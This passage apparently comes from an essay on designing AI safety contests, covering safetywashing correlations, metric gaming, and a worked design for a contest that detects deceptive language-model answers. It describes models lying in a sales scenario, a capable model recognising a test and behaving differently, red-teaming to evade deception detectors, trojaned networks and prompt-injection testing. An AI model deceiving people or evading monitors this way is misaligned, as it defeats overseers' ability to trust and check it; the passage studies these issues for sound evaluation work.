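The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, later paid for tests instead of methods. Its SafeBench contest offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks. One winner, AgentDojo, tests whether an AI agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in the material it is working with. Researchers have continued to use AgentDojo, so SafeBench rewarded something others wanted. It is hard to say whether the prize contributed to this, because AgentDojo was already public.

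### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and several universities, also examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. The title refers to presenting ordinary improvements in ability as progress on safety.

They took 26 chat models and combined their results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model. This was a weighted average that gave more weight to the tests that best separated the models. They then compared the ranking by capability with the ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation:

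1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank A, B, C, D on capability and A, B, D, C on safety. The ranks of C and D each differ by one place, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. If the safety ranking were the reverse of the capability ranking, the correlation would be −100%.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
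|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Good conversation, as judged by a language model | 79% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have used to get harmful answers | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −88% |

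For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model.

Sometimes a different formula can stop a safety score from rewarding accuracy. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and always says 95%, while another is right 60% of the time and always says 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but in the simplest version of the score, where lower is better, the first gets 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and the second gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The difference comes entirely from accuracy. On one language test,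 Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 20.1% between accuracy and a measure that leaves accuracy out.

They recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability and, where possible, measure things that capability does not improve. They doubt that researchers can solve the problem by agreeing to compare methods only on the same model, since later work has tended to ignore such agreements. Contest organisers, however, can require a common model, as Concordia's did by giving every entry the same small one.

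### Objections to the study

A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' online summary, pointed out that the correlations reflect the models of the time more than the benchmarks. Newer models may be both more capable and safer because their developers also gave them more safety training. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the correlation for weapons knowledge could turn positive. Someone could also make a benchmark look independent of capability by choosing which models to test. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations might not persist, but called them a practical starting point and thought the method made most sense for models with similar training.

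The number of models tested also matters. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that one safety score had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge among the first nine models tested, but only 0.16 among 20. If organisers report a correlation from only a handful of models, it may be due to chance.

A low correlation doesn't mean a benchmark is good, either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. AgentHarm, one of the tests Wang and colleagues ran, gives an AI agent harmful tasks and measures how much of each it completes. The safest of 18 models by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with some of the lowest scores on difficult science questions. It may have refused the tasks, or tried and failed. Both outcomes count as equally safe, so a weak model can look safe until its capabilities improve.

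Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model. Organisers of a contest on bias would therefore need to say which kind of bias they mean and check that their test measures it.

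### Eight design choices

The table sets out the main options, with a reason for each from the contests and what it is likely to cost.

| Choice | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden final test | Several Concordia teams did much better on the stories they had seen | New material each time, which outsiders can't check in advance |
| Limit on entries per team | Groups of 20 programs took the top two places in a 2005 prisoner's dilemma contest | Honest teams can try fewer ideas, and false names get round it |
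| Published code | It helps outsiders spot cheating and build on earlier entries | Some teams stay away, as Overmind's did |
| Retraining by organisers | A trained network's code doesn't show what the network will do | Days of computing for each finalist, and late results |
| Separate tracks | Submissions to MineRL rose when it added an easier one | A small field becomes smaller still |
| Research prizes | A BASALT team won one for ambitious work that finished ninth | Expert judges, who may not change what people attempt |
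| Several ranking rules | The safest poker program and the biggest winner were often different | No single champion to announce |
| Paid search for exploits | Melting Pot's organisers did not expect hand-written entries | Money and delay, with no guarantee of finding everything |

A hidden final test probably does the most good for the effort, especially when combined with a limit on how often entrants can check their scores. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) allowed five submissions a day on a practice set, or about 450 before the final phase began. The best score from that many attempts is partly luck, as with the private versions on Chatbot Arena. If 450 detectors are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, the best will score about 93% on a practice set of 1,000 networks but should fall back to about 90% on a separate final test.

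Competitions need not require entrants to publish their code. The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) required only prizewinners to share their code and models with the organisers, who checked them before naming the winners. One rule banned entrants from training extra trojaned networks, because this would have favoured teams with more computers. The organisers trusted the other teams to follow it. This approach takes far fewer resources than MineRL's checks, but losing teams could have broken the rule unnoticed.

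The paid search for exploits has the weakest direct evidence, because none of the contests described here seems to have tried it. Before the launch, organisers would pay a few people to get the highest score they can without meeting the goal, then change the rules and pay them to try again. The Inverse Scaling Prize's organisers thought of the swapped answers themselves, but organisers can't count on doing this, because they tend to imagine the entries they hope for.

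### When entrants use coding agents

Coding agents make it easier to find flaws in a scoring rule, since organisers can ask one to attack the rule overnight. They also make it easier for entrants to find those flaws. Few people could submit dozens of programs when each took months to write, but language models can now write a working StarCraft bot in an hour. Limiting the number of teams does little if one team can test thousands of variations against the public score, so it becomes more important to limit scored attempts and use a fresh final test.

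Organisers could also limit how many entries each person may submit. This would stop one entrant from flooding the contest, but it wouldn't help much if more people submitted entries.

Entrants may also not understand a method that an agent built for them. A safety contest could ask finalists to explain why their method works and predict where it will fail, then test those predictions. This would take too much of the judges' time to do for every entry. Doing well wouldn't prove that a method is safe to use, since a convincing explanation can still be wrong. But if a team can't say when its method fails, users probably have little reason to trust it.

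### An example: detecting deceptive answers

Suppose organisers want a program that reads a language model's answers and flags the deceptive ones, meaning those intended to mislead even though the model can answer correctly. They need examples with reliable labels. One way to get them is to ask a model each question many times when it has no reason to lie, and keep the questions it nearly always gets right. The organisers then ask those questions again in a situation that gives the model a reason to mislead someone, such as selling a faulty car.

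They might choose F1 as the metric, because it is common in this kind of work. F1 combines two proportions: how many of the flagged answers are deceptive (*P*), and how many of the deceptive answers the program flags (*R*). The formula is

2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The easiest way to score well is to flag everything. If 600 of 1,000 answers are deceptive, flagging everything catches all 600 but also wrongly flags the 400 honest ones, whereas a real detector might catch 360 and wrongly flag 40.

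| Entry | *P* | *R* | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Real detector | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% |

An entry that flags every answer as deceptive is useless, but it can win a contest scored by F1. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in R-Judge, a benchmark in which models decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Always answering "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. Balanced accuracy fixes this by averaging the success rates on deceptive and honest answers, so flagging everything scores only 50%.

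The next cheapest entry is a fact-checker. If all the deceptive answers are false and all the honest ones are true, a program that knows a lot of facts will get a perfect score without detecting deception at all. This would be safetywashing in a contest, because a bigger model would make a better fact-checker. The organisers can prevent it by using equal numbers of four kinds of answer:

| | True | False |
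|---|---|---|
| Honest | Correct answer | Honest mistake |
| Deceptive | Misleading but accurate answer | Lie |

A fact-checker flags both the lies and the honest mistakes, so it catches half of the deceptive answers and wrongly flags half of the honest ones, for a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Entrants could still exploit the way the organisers made the examples. If every deceptive answer comes from a model playing a car salesman, a detector can learn to recognise sales talk, much as the trojan detectors could learn what one method of planting trojans does to a network. The final test should therefore use models and situations that entrants haven't seen, and rank entries by both their average and their worst result across the situations. After that, a red-teaming round could reward people for training models to deceive in ways that the leading detectors fail to flag. This would also produce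 methods for avoiding detection, a risk that the trojan contest's organisers limited by using only small image networks.

Even with these precautions, the contest would not measure how well detectors catch deception that a model develops by itself, for reasons nobody thought to test. The labels also assume that a model knows something if it usually gives the right answer when it has no reason to lie, but such a model could still be confused by the sales scenario rather than lying in it. A very capable model might recognise the test and behave honestly throughout. The winner could fairly claim to have the best detector for several known kinds of deception, which would be useful, but not a general lie detector.

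### Is there a score worth optimising?

Some researchers doubt that safety can be reduced to a score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known risks and 79% rely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm.

A pass rate can be a poor guide to risk even for known problems. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse harmful requests by how common those requests are. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. The gap in expected failures is much larger than these rates suggest, because requests for sexual content were over 100 times as common in their sample of conversations. By their formula, about one in every 100,000 queries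 would be a self-harm request that the model fails to refuse, and about 900 would be requests for sexual content that it fails to refuse. (Their table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match the formula.) The formula doesn't account for how bad each failure would be, and one serious failure on self-harm could matter more than many on sexual content.

This is a strong objection to any single leaderboard for "safety". It is weaker against a contest with a narrow goal, like telling lies from honest mistakes, as long as nobody presents the result as a general safety rating. Organisers can also reward people for finding failures rather than for raising a score. The Inverse Scaling Prize did this, and its reviewers could consider a failure's importance as well as how clearly it appeared in the data. Such a contest can never show that a model is safe, but it gives entrants a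 reason to look for risks that existing benchmarks miss.

### Will strict rules drive people away?

Participation in MineRL fell by more than half over the three years of its restricted contest, and the organisers at the 2022 discussion thought that compulsory code sharing and formal write-ups discouraged people from entering. Safety contests have few entrants to lose if 18 teams is a good turnout.

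Most of the strict requirements can wait until the end of a competition. Anyone could enter with a short form and a working baseline, and only the few teams in line for a prize would have to hand over their code, explain their method and let the organisers retrain their entry. Entrants would need to know this from the start, or they might spend months on something that can't qualify. Some teams would still stay away, particularly companies with secrets to protect.

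How thoroughly organisers should check entries depends on the purpose of the contest. If they mainly want to bring new people into AI safety, an easy track with few checks is worth having even if its ranking means little. If a company or government will rely on the winning method, five thoroughly checked entries are more useful than 50 unchecked ones.
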